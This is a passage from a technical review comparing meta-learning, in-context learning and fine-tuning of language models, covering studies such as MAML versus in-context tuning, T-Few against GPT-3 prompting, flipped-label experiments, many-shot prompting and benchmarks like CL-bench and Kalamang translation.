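| π0 | 36% | 63% | 97–99% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 45% | 73% | 97–99% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 5% | 31% | 97–99% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 28% | 61% | 97–99% |

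When fine-tuned on all the demonstrations, the models look almost equally good, but with 50 demonstrations the best model succeeds three times as often as the worst. Good performance before fine-tuning also doesn't predict fast learning. N1.6 and N1.7 reportedly do better than N1.5 without any demonstrations, yet N1.5 learned from fewer demonstrations on three of the four suites.

On the suite of longer tasks, π0.5 succeeded 63.5% of the time with 25 demonstrations, while no other model tested exceeded 56% with 100. It has the same architecture as π0, so its advantage over π0 probably comes mainly from pretraining. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result among several saved versions of a model. They also come from a single random selection of demonstrations per model family, and real robots may need more demonstrations.

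Chand and Villa Floran also ran a test much like ANIL, fine-tuning only the part of each model that produces movements and freezing the part that processes images and language. With all the demonstrations for the longer tasks, success fell from 98% to 47% for π0.5 and from 85% to 30% for π0. Success rates for the three newer GR00T models changed by at most six points. GR00T's pretraining had kept the image and language part largely frozen, so the movement part had already learned to work with fixed features, while the two parts of the π models had trained together. The families also differ in their data, size and design, so the test doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows that fine-tuning only the movement part can work well for one pretrained model and badly for another on the same tasks.

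## Both approaches on the same language tasks

On the image benchmarks, methods often differed in their network and earlier training as well as in how they learned a new task. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, compared MAML with in-context tuning under nearly equal conditions. Both methods started from the same pretrained language models, trained on the same tasks and used five examples of each new task.

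### MAML against in-context tuning

The tasks came from two collections. LAMA tests factual knowledge, and each of its 29 relations served as a task. For the relation between countries and their capitals, for example, the model would see five solved cases and then complete "Peru" with one of 21,000 words. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice is right. A model could raise its score by repeating a common answer from the examples, so Chen and colleagues pruned the data until every answer made up less than 2.5% of the cases.

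BinaryClfs has 204 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging the sentiment or topic of a text. Chen and colleagues tested on 73 of them and kept similar tasks out of training. They measured AUC, the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 50. Every task in both collections came with a written instruction.

The table includes *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on many tasks to answer from the instruction alone.

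| Method | LAMA, BERT-Base | LAMA, BERT-Large | BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Medium | BinaryClfs, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without meta-training, 5 examples | 14.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| Instruction tuning, no examples | 14.6 | 18.0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| MAML, 5 examples | 16.9 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning, then fine-tuning on 5 examples | 20.0 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning, 5 examples | 19.6 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

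In-context tuning beat MAML in every column, by 2.7 to 5.9 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to pretrained language models' ability to continue patterns in a prompt. But instruction tuning followed by fine-tuning came within 0.4 points of in-context tuning every time, though it puts no examples in the prompt and learns the new task by gradient steps, as MAML does. MAML's deficit therefore seems to come from the bi-level training rather than from weight updates. On GPT-2 Large, MAML with five examples did worse than the instruction-tuned model with none.

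A stronger version of MAML might have done better. Chen and colleagues used first-order MAML with a single task in each inner update, and *MAML-en-LLM* criticises them for both choices. The models were also small and are now old, and the largest one trained with MAML had 774 million weights.

In-context tuning seemed to do better relative to fine-tuning on larger models. With one LAMA example, in-context tuning scored 16.3 and fine-tuning 17.5 on BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights. On DeBERTa-XLarge, which has 900 million, in-context tuning scored 26.0 and fine-tuning 24.7. Fine-tuning may have the advantage when there are more examples. Chen and colleagues note that Min and colleagues found that their similar method, MetaICL, did worse than instruction tuning followed by fine-tuning. Min and colleagues used 16 examples per task.

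In-context tuning also reduced the variance due to the order of the examples, by 68% on LAMA and 83% on BinaryClfs compared with prompting an untuned model. This is probably because the model was trained on many different orders.

According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), developers increasingly use in-context tuning instead of standard fine-tuning to adapt models to new domains. Its experiments cover four open models and eight test sets in translation, database queries and semantic parsing. The results depended heavily on how the training demonstrations were chosen. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from closely related ones at test time. Models trained with demonstrations similar to the query did worse when no similar example was available, and they more often copied an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations, both within a prompt and across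 batches, avoided both problems. The failure with random demonstrations resembles the memorisation problem in MAML, where the model can also do its training tasks without learning to use the examples.

### A bi-level objective for prompting

*MAML-en-LLM* uses bi-level training to prepare a model to learn from prompts. The inner and outer loops work as in MAML, except that each training input contains demonstrations and a query. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the model learns from up to 16 demonstrations.

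The model was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million weights, and the tasks came from a collection of 142. The baseline was MetaICL, which minimises the in-context objective directly. The table gives average scores on test tasks from domains that did not appear in training. One bi-level version uses a single adapted copy in each outer update, and the other combines four.

| Training tasks → test tasks | MetaICL | Bi-level, 1 copy | Bi-level, 4 copies |
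|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets → small datasets | 42.5 | 34.6 | 43.2 |
| Classification → classification | 38.1 | 42.9 | 40.7 |
| Other tasks → classification | 36.1 | 31.6 | 32.5 |
| Question answering → question answering | 59.9 | 62.0 | 59.4 |
| Other tasks → question answering | 38.3 | 34.9 | 40.5 |
| Other tasks → inference between sentences | 78.9 | 80.6 | 60.5 |
| Other tasks → paraphrase | 59.9 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
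| Average | 50.5 | 45.7 | 44.4 |

The paper reports five wins out of seven for bi-level training, but that count uses the better of the two versions in each row. Each version alone wins only three rows and has a lower average than MetaICL. The large loss on paraphrase, a row with only one test dataset, explains much of the gap, but MetaICL still has the highest average when that row is excluded.

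The results were better for *channel* models, which choose the label that makes the input most probable. With these models, both bi-level versions averaged about 53.2, compared with 50.3 for MetaICL. However, MetaICL's paraphrase score in that comparison matches its score in one of the question-answering rows to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, in which case the true gap could be smaller or larger.

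A further experiment tested whether bi-level training had made the model easier to fine-tune. Each standard model took 16 gradient steps on examples from the test tasks. The average score rose by about 1.2 points for MetaICL and by 1.1 to 1.2 for the two bi-level versions, so bi-level training brought no visible advantage, although its objective is designed for fast adaptation. The step size was a hundredth of the one used in training, and larger steps might have shown a difference.

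Some of the benefit may also come from the optimiser. On a small sample of the sentence-inference tasks, bi-level training with plain gradient descent in both loops scored about 36, much the same as MetaICL's 35. It scored about 42 with AdamW in both loops and AdamW's running averages shared between them. Training took 12 hours, compared with 5 for MetaICL.

### Meta-learning a prompt across users

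The outer loop can also search for a better prompt instead of better weights. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tested this by treating each user of a language model as a task. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept its weights fixed throughout. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads a user's labelled history and follows a shared instruction to write a short profile of that user.
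2. The profile goes into the prompt, and the model predicts how the user would label new items.
3. After seeing its mistakes on several users, the model rewrites the shared instruction. The program keeps the version that does best on a separate group of users.

Byrne and colleagues used 40 users for training, 30 for choosing the instruction and 200 for testing. One task was to predict which of 15 categories a user would give a news article, and the other was to predict a product rating from 1 to 5.

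| What the prompt contains | Correct news categories | Average rating error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a different user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Profile written under the original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Profile written under the evolved instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| The user's 20 most relevant past items | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The evolved instruction did no better than the handwritten one it started from, and it did not significantly beat one evolved with profiles drawn from the wrong users' histories. On ratings, putting past items directly in the prompt, which is ordinary in-context learning, was clearly best, presumably because a short profile loses details such as how strict a user is.

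Byrne and colleagues argue that the method failed because the outer objective scores a profile about the same whether or not it belongs to the right user. When they swapped the histories among the 30 selection users, accuracy on news fell by 3.3 points, which was not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 5.0 points to a loss of 11.7. On the 200 test users, profiles from the wrong person scored 8 points lower than those from a standard profile method. That difference is well inside the interval, so the swap test was probably too small to show that the objective is unaffected by mismatched profiles. Training on only 40 users may also explain the failure, although accuracy showed no upward trend as the number rose from 10 to 40.

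### Fine-tuning a small model or prompting a large one

Most developers choose between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, using nine datasets with 20 to 70 examples each. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-weight model already trained on many tasks with written instructions. Their method, T-Few, leaves T0's weights unchanged and learns a few vectors that scale its activations, which take up 4.2 MB per task.

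| Method | Weights | Accuracy | Operations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few, fine-tuned | 11 billion | 72.4% | 1.1 trillion |
| T0, no examples | 11 billion | 66.9% | 1.1 trillion |
| T5+LM, prompted | 11 billion | 49.6% | 45 trillion |
| GPT-3, prompted | 13 billion | 60.3% | 100 trillion |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175 billion | 66.6% | 1,400 trillion |

T-Few beat the largest GPT-3 by almost six points with a sixteenth as many weights. But T0 had already matched GPT-3 without any examples, so earlier training on many tasks accounts for much of T-Few's lead over prompting. Fine-tuning on the new examples added 5.5 points. T0 was less accurate with demonstrations in its prompt than without them, perhaps because it had been trained to answer without them. The table therefore compares two whole systems more than two ways of learning from the same examples.

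On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for a human baseline. Liu and colleagues used the same recipe for every task, so these results do not depend on large validation sets.

### The cost of each prediction

GPT-3 needed about 1,300 times as many operations per prediction as T-Few. Prompt length accounts for a factor of 40, because GPT-3 processed 41 demonstrations along with every query, or 4,121 tokens instead of 103. GPT-3's size accounts for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 2 comes from T0's design, in which each token passes through only about half the weights.

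Comparing T-Few with T5+LM removes the differences in size and design. Training T-Few took 27,000 trillion operations, but each prediction then took about 44 trillion fewer than with T5+LM. Fine-tuning would therefore use less computation in total after about 600 predictions. An office with 41 labelled messages of this length and a hundred new ones a day would reach that point in about a week. Liu and colleagues estimated that training took half an hour on one graphics card and cost about $2 at the time.

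Caching reduces the computation per prediction when every query uses the same demonstrations. In models where a token's activations depend only on earlier tokens, a program can process the demonstrations once, store their activations, and then process only each new query. A prompted model then needs roughly as many operations per prediction as a fine-tuned model of the same size and design, apart from the extra attention to the stored tokens. It also needs no further training.

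However, Liu and colleagues calculate that storing the activations for 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each would take more than 144 GB of memory with GPT-3. Fine-tuning therefore most clearly saves computing resources when a task has long demonstrations and many queries, or when it lets a developer use a much smaller model.

### The same model on both sides

Earlier studies had concluded that prompted models handle unfamiliar data better than fine-tuned ones. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, point out that these studies usually compared a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. One study compared GPT-3 with a model that had a five-hundredth as many weights. Mosbach and colleagues used the same seven OPT models for both methods, with 16 examples each.

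In their main tests, a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from two standard datasets, RTE and MNLI. The unfamiliar data came from HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, so a model that relies on shared words often answers incorrectly. The table gives fine-tuning's average accuracy on HANS minus prompting's, in percentage points.

| Weights | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
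|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly better at two model sizes and about equal to prompting at the others. Comparing models of different sizes would have suggested the opposite, because with RTE examples the prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher than the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter one.

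Mosbach and colleagues write that fine-tuning also wins at 30 billion weights. This does not match their table, in which the stage of fine-tuning to keep was chosen by accuracy on familiar data. Fine-tuning looks better when the stage is chosen by accuracy on the unfamiliar data, but this requires labelled examples of that data. In one test, as few as 50 were enough to identify the good stages, which is still three times the size of the support set. Choosing by accuracy on familiar data also takes extra labels, so the fine-tuned models in effect used more than 16 examples.

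Both methods were unreliable. When MNLI supplied the examples, only four of ten prompts gave good results on HANS, even with the largest model. On a third dataset, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer. Fine-tuning had more room to improve because it could use more examples. Larger fine-tuned models became more accurate on HANS as the number of examples rose to 128, whereas a prompt with 32 RTE examples already exceeded OPT's context window.

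### New facts and what follows from them

All these tasks required a model to learn how to map inputs to answers. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead studied how well Gemini 1.5 Flash could use new facts. They put invented facts either in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data, then asked the model about conclusions that the text implied but did not state.

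The largest difference was on reversals. The training text named a fictional celebrity and then gave a description, such as a film the person had directed. In the test, the model had to choose among four names when given the description. The prompted model was almost always right, and the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong.

The way fine-tuning works suggests why. If the training text contains "Ms Okoye is our auditor", gradient steps make "our auditor" more probable after "Ms Okoye is", but nothing in the loss directly makes "Ms Okoye" more probable after "Our auditor is". A prompted model has the whole sentence in its context when it answers, so it can use the fact in either direction.

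The near-zero score exaggerates the problem, since guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model had learned to choose those names whatever the question was, so the test measured a learned bias as well as missing knowledge.

Prompting had a smaller advantage in the other tests:

- With 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting was still better at reversals, but by less.
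- On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance and prompting did much better. Some conclusions can be guessed from which words tend to occur together, but most cannot.
- The largest test had 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories. Fine-tuning managed some reversals here, perhaps because related facts offered another route to the answer. Prompting was better overall, although its prompt contained only an eighth of the documents. Both methods struggled when training gave only one fact about a category.

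Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by adding to the fine-tuning data rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions that a model wrote when prompted with the documents. The resulting model did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better in many of the other tests. Gradient descent can therefore store these conclusions in the weights, but training on the original text alone often doesn't produce them. The experiments used only one model, and the nonsense words may have affected the two methods differently.

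### Artificial languages

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on languages that could not have appeared in their pretraining data. Each language is a set of strings built by a grammar. In one language, for example, part of a string can be either "6 5" or "6 4 5", and other rules determine the order of the parts. The models received up to 1,024 example strings and no instructions.

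A model passed the test if it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. Ghosh and colleagues report the result as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every fine-tuned model exceeded 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also scored higher for most models when both methods used the same number of examples, and its lead grew as that number increased. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in three models of about 7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

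In these equal comparisons, the examples fitted in the context window. By Chlon and Huang's analysis, fine-tuning's lead therefore suggests that the prompted models did not use some of the information in their prompts. Repeating the strings in the prompt did not help and usually made the results worse.

The choice of symbols also affected prompting more than fine-tuning. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, prompting gave its worst results. Prompting evidently relied on what the model had already learned about the symbols, even though their meaning was irrelevant to the task.

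Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar languages, which they made by changing one to five rules of the grammar the models had learned. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both generalised only to the language with one changed rule. Because the models received no examples of the changed languages, the test measured how far the learned rules carried over, not how quickly either method could learn a new language from a few examples.

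### Why the results conflict

Besides model size, the amount of fine-tuning explains part of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues observe that studies favouring prompting typically fine-tuned too little, in some cases with a single pass over the examples. In their experiments, the best results came after a median of 7.5 passes for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3. Mosbach and colleagues used 40. Fine-tuning would probably have done much worse in either study with only one pass over 16 examples.

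The results also depend on the number of examples. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three demonstrations in a prompt matched instruction tuning on 5,000 examples. Tuning kept improving with more data, while prompting peaked and then declined, sharply beyond 900 demonstrations. A study with three examples and one with several thousand could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Newer models may handle long prompts better, so they may not show the same decline.

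The choice of measure can also affect which method looks better. Suppose fine-tuning gives an average loss of 1.0 on correct strings and 1.1 on strings with an error, while prompting gives 1.2 and 1.6. Fine-tuning has the lower loss on correct strings, but prompting has the larger gap between the two kinds, 0.4 compared with 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues preferred to measure how well a model distinguished correct strings from incorrect ones, because they found that loss often fell on both together.

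Public datasets may be contaminated, meaning that the model saw the test questions in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues found signs of this in MNLI, one of the datasets that Mosbach and colleagues used. On MNLI, fine-tuning did better than prompting on unfamiliar data, whereas the two tied on artificial languages. Contamination is one possible reason for the difference. Another is that sentence pairs from a different dataset are unfamiliar in a different way from strings from a different grammar.

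The largest remaining difference is that fine-tuning did best when many examples followed one rule and the test used the same rule, as with the artificial languages, while prompting did best when each fact appeared in one form and the test required another. Experiments on medium-sized models in *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* suggest a possible cause. Fine-tuning suppressed input features that the training task did not need, while prompting preserved them but relied more on assumptions from pretraining. The preserved features would help prompting with unexpected questions about a fact, and its reliance on pretraining would explain why unusual symbols hurt it.

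For the office, this distinction could matter more than the number of messages. If the office has hundreds of sorted messages and a stable rule, fine-tuning would probably be better. A list of current clients and auditors would be more useful in the prompt, because the model may have to use it in ways that no sorted message illustrates.

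## What large language models learn from demonstrations

When a prompted model puts the sixth office message in the right tray, it may have learned the staff's rule from the five examples. It may also have relied on what it had learned about urgent mail in training, and used the examples only to identify the two possible answers. Researchers distinguish between these explanations by changing the labels in the demonstrations and checking whether the model's answers change too.

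### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with labels chosen at random from the task's possible answers. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 points, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated news sentences did more damage, lowering accuracy by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly.

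The demonstrations in these tests therefore seem to have mainly shown the model the kind of text involved and the allowed answers. As the comparison in bits showed, examples can correct a model's predictions about answers without conveying a rule. The loss was small on average but varied a lot. Yoo, Kim and colleagues found in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that the importance of correct labels depended heavily on the dataset and the prompt. Random labels are also a mild test, because in a two-way task about half of them are right by chance, so they don't consistently contradict the model's existing predictions.

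In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the example labels in two-way tasks, so that a positive film review was labelled negative, but scored the answers against the original labels. A model unaffected by the flipped examples would keep its usual score, and one whose answers always matched the flipped labels would score 0%. Small models stayed close to their usual scores. Large models fell far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the largest Codex model dropped from 90% to 22.5%.

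When meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual ones, small models lost more accuracy than large ones. Instruction tuning made models better at using meaningless labels but less likely to follow flipped labels, so it seems to have increased both their reliance on the labels' usual meanings and their ability to learn from the examples.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used similar changes to measure task recognition and task learning separately in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets.

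| Labels in the demonstrations | Can the model recognise a known task? | Can it learn which label goes with which input? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Random, from the usual set | Yes | No |
| Meaningless symbols, used consistently | Not from the labels | Yes |

Accuracy with random labels was well above chance but improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas accuracy with meaningless symbols as labels improved with both. Small models could therefore already recognize a task, but learning one depended on model size and the number of demonstrations.

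The last row of the table still involves some recognition. If the demonstrations are film reviews, a model that knows about praise and criticism only has to work out which symbol stands for each. That takes one bit of information, far less than learning an unfamiliar rule would. These experiments show that large models can attach new labels to familiar categories, but not that they can learn new ones.

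### Training can matter more than size

Later work suggests that size was only part of the explanation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises. Each exercise contained a definition of a label, term or rule and a question that could be answered only from that definition. They fine-tuned one copy of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 57 million tokens of these exercises and another copy on the original documents.

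The exercises raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on TREC (types of question), 17.2 on DBpedia (types of encyclopedia entry) and 3.7 on Yahoo (topics of question), although they included none of these datasets or their labels. Accuracy also rose on all three when the meanings of the usual labels were swapped. So a small model can get better at following a prompt's labels without being made larger. But the benefit did not extend to a set of reasoning tasks that also define things in the prompt, where scores fell by a few points.

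A model that readily follows its prompt is also easier to mislead. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents preceded each question, and none, four or all came from the right subject. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

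Uzunoglu and colleagues explain this by saying that a model needs to store less information in its weights if the same information is available in its context. Following flipped labels is a sign of learning, but in practice the labels might be wrong, and a model that relies on its prior knowledge would then do better.

### From a few demonstrations to thousands

Early language models had room for only a few dozen demonstrations. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the much longer context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro to test hundreds or thousands. Translation into Bemba and Kurdish kept improving up to nearly a thousand example sentences. Many demonstrations could also override what the model had learned in pretraining. In a sentiment task with flipped labels, the model did badly with a few demonstrations, but with hundreds it predicted the flipped labels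 almost as accurately as the ordinary ones.

More examples did not always help. Summaries of news articles improved up to about 50 examples and then got worse, partly because the model began to invent dates and times.

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar limits in two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Their main test was Banking77, in which a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The smaller model improved steadily up to about 50–70 examples per category, or 3,850–5,390 in all, and then levelled off. Changing the order of the examples still moved accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

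They suggest that attention can make little use of further examples once the pattern is clear. Prompt length may be a simpler explanation. At 25 tokens per example, 5,390 examples would take about 135,000 tokens, slightly more than the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 was designed to handle.

The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one with small and moderate numbers of examples. The smaller model caught up as the number grew, and the larger one lost accuracy at the longest prompt tested.

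Choosing the examples well worked better than adding more. The best result came from only 77 examples, the ones most similar to the message being sorted. Similar examples became less useful in larger sets, probably because they repeated one another, and random selection then held up better. Random selection also did better than taking equal numbers from every category. Upasani and colleagues note that this comparison may favor random selection, because overall accuracy gives more weight to common categories.

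Results on other tasks, all with the larger model, depended on how much the examples could add:

| Kind of task | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts from documents, reasoning over a passage | Consistent improvement |
| School mathematics and science questions | Sharp improvement from the first few, then little change |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Small improvement from the first few |
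| Translation between well-documented languages | Small but steady improvement |

The translation result fits the improvement in Bemba and Kurdish. A model trained on a lot of German text has little to learn from more German sentences, but each Bemba sentence may contain words that were rare in its training data.

### Do reasoning models still need demonstrations?

Demonstrations can reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that demonstrations consistently lowered the scores of its reasoning model R1, and advised users to describe the problem directly. A possible reason is that R1 had learned its own way of solving problems through reinforcement learning, and the examples led it to use a different one. Adding more examples can also reduce accuracy, even when they include the reasoning. When Upasani and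 colleagues gave Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, worked solutions to GPQA questions, accuracy rose up to four examples, then levelled off and fell.

In these tasks, the instruction already explains what to do. When the rule appears only in the examples, a reasoning model needs them as much as any other model does, and can use them very well. In one test from *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gave the position of every word on a grid, then showed examples of a rule such as "move two places down" without stating it in words. The reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash worked out the rule and applied it to new words almost without error.

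Demonstrations have therefore probably become much less useful for reminding a model of familiar tasks but remained useful for defining new ones. Most of the evidence for the strongest current models comes from new tasks, and the studies rarely compare different numbers of examples.

### Tasks that are new to the model

The tests below use invented or little-known material. They differ in whether the prompt supplies worked examples, written rules, both or neither.

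| Test | What the model receives | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word endings | Both: a list of endings and examples of combining them | 8 of 17 open models clearly preferred the right form |
| Words on a hidden grid | Examples only | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 largely failed on grids |
| Translating Kalamang | Both: a grammar book and example sentences | 50.8 into Kalamang and 46.7 into English, out of 100 |
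| CL-bench | Mostly written rules and facts | 25.8% of tasks |
| CL-bench Life | Mostly personal messages and records | 21.0% on average for four models |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Examples only | 98.5% and 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Neither: the model must explore | 100% |

The low scores mostly come from older or smaller models, so the table can't rank the tests by difficulty.

### Invented word endings

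Yang and colleagues designed a test in which copying an example and applying the rules give different answers. A prompt might define the endings "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to form "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", whereas copying the endings of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new words and endings.

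Of 17 open models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it 30% or less, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference. A Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the definitions.

To see which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one part at a time. In the models that copied, blocking the ending of the nearest example had the larger effect. In those that applied the definitions, blocking the word "many" in the question did. They then followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its pretraining:

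- After 336 to 630 billion tokens, the question overtook the nearest example as the main influence on the answer.
- After about 1.5 trillion, the model began to pick the right form from four options more often than chance.
- After about 3.6 trillion, it could write the form without being given any options.

The model could copy the word, recall each ending and repeat combinations from the examples long before it could put these parts together to do the whole task. In a smaller model, suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying did not make it able to put the parts together, but practice did. When synthetic documents with similar exercises made up 3% of SmolLM2's further training, the model went from almost never writing the right form to doing so nearly every time. Larger models trained on such documents improved on this test but not on other tests of combining rules.

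### A structure that the prompt only implies

In the harder version of the grid test by Lepori and colleagues, the prompt lists the words in the order a random walk across the grid would visit them, without giving their positions. Each word is therefore next to the previous one on the grid. The model has to infer the grid from this list, then learn a rule from up to ten examples of moves on it.

Four open models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, developed activations that reflected the grid, with similar patterns for neighbouring words. However, they could not reliably use this encoding for anything else, and their best results were about 40%, on a grid of 16 words. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the positions, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle.

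GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models often recognised that the words formed a grid, but the grading did not check whether they had put each word in the right place. Many simpler tests would miss this failure because their examples give the model everything it needs in a usable form. In the office, a rule that depends on who reports to whom would be harder to apply if the model had to work out the hierarchy from the messages.

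### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. They scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with those in a reference translation.

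The best models scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang and 44.7 into English. A person who learned from the same materials scored 57.0 and 51.6. In April 2025, Meta reported scores of 50.8 and 46.7 for Llama 4 Maverick with the whole book in its prompt. With only half the book, the model scored 54.0 and 46.4, so the second half did not help overall.

The book contains both explanations and translated examples. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that almost all the benefit for translation came from the examples. Grammatical information did help with more linguistic tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A person may learn a lot from a rule about word order, but the models they tested seem to have learned mostly from example sentences.

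### CL-bench and written rules

CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can use new knowledge from documents. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. The contexts include the laws of a fictional country, the manual of a new product and a set of experimental measurements. The experts invented the material, altered existing facts or used very specialised sources. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

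In the February 2026 results, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. One task gave the models the manual for a fleet of delivery drones and a request for an urgent flight using a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not specify the drone or the destination.

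Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, independently of the others, it would solve only 24% of the tasks. A model can therefore score low even if it learned most of what the documents contained.

Most of CL-bench's requirements test the use of written information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of them and found that 71.6% were stated in the task or context, while only 2.0% had to be inferred from examples. CL-bench therefore gives little evidence about learning from demonstrations. The most relevant category requires models to find patterns in data or work out how a simulated system behaves. Models averaged about 11.8% in this category, roughly six points below the others. However, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1%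 on experimental data, so finding patterns was not uniformly harder than applying rules.

More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Organising the material first helped more. In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model write practice tasks about a document and another try to solve them. The method turned the failures into a short written guide and added it to the prompt, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% in their tests. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so stronger models may now do much better.

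CL-bench Life uses the same kind of scoring for everyday material, such as group chats, fitness logs and revision histories. When it appeared, the best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna. On average, these solved 14.6% of the tasks but met about 70% of the individual requirements.

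Many of the models' failures involved things the user had said earlier and did not repeat in the final request. In one conversation, a user said chess notation was hard to follow, then two turns later asked which moves would have been better. All four models answered in chess notation. Qi and colleagues had the models first list the user's requirements and the facts to look up, then answer and check the answer against the list. The average rose to 21.0%.

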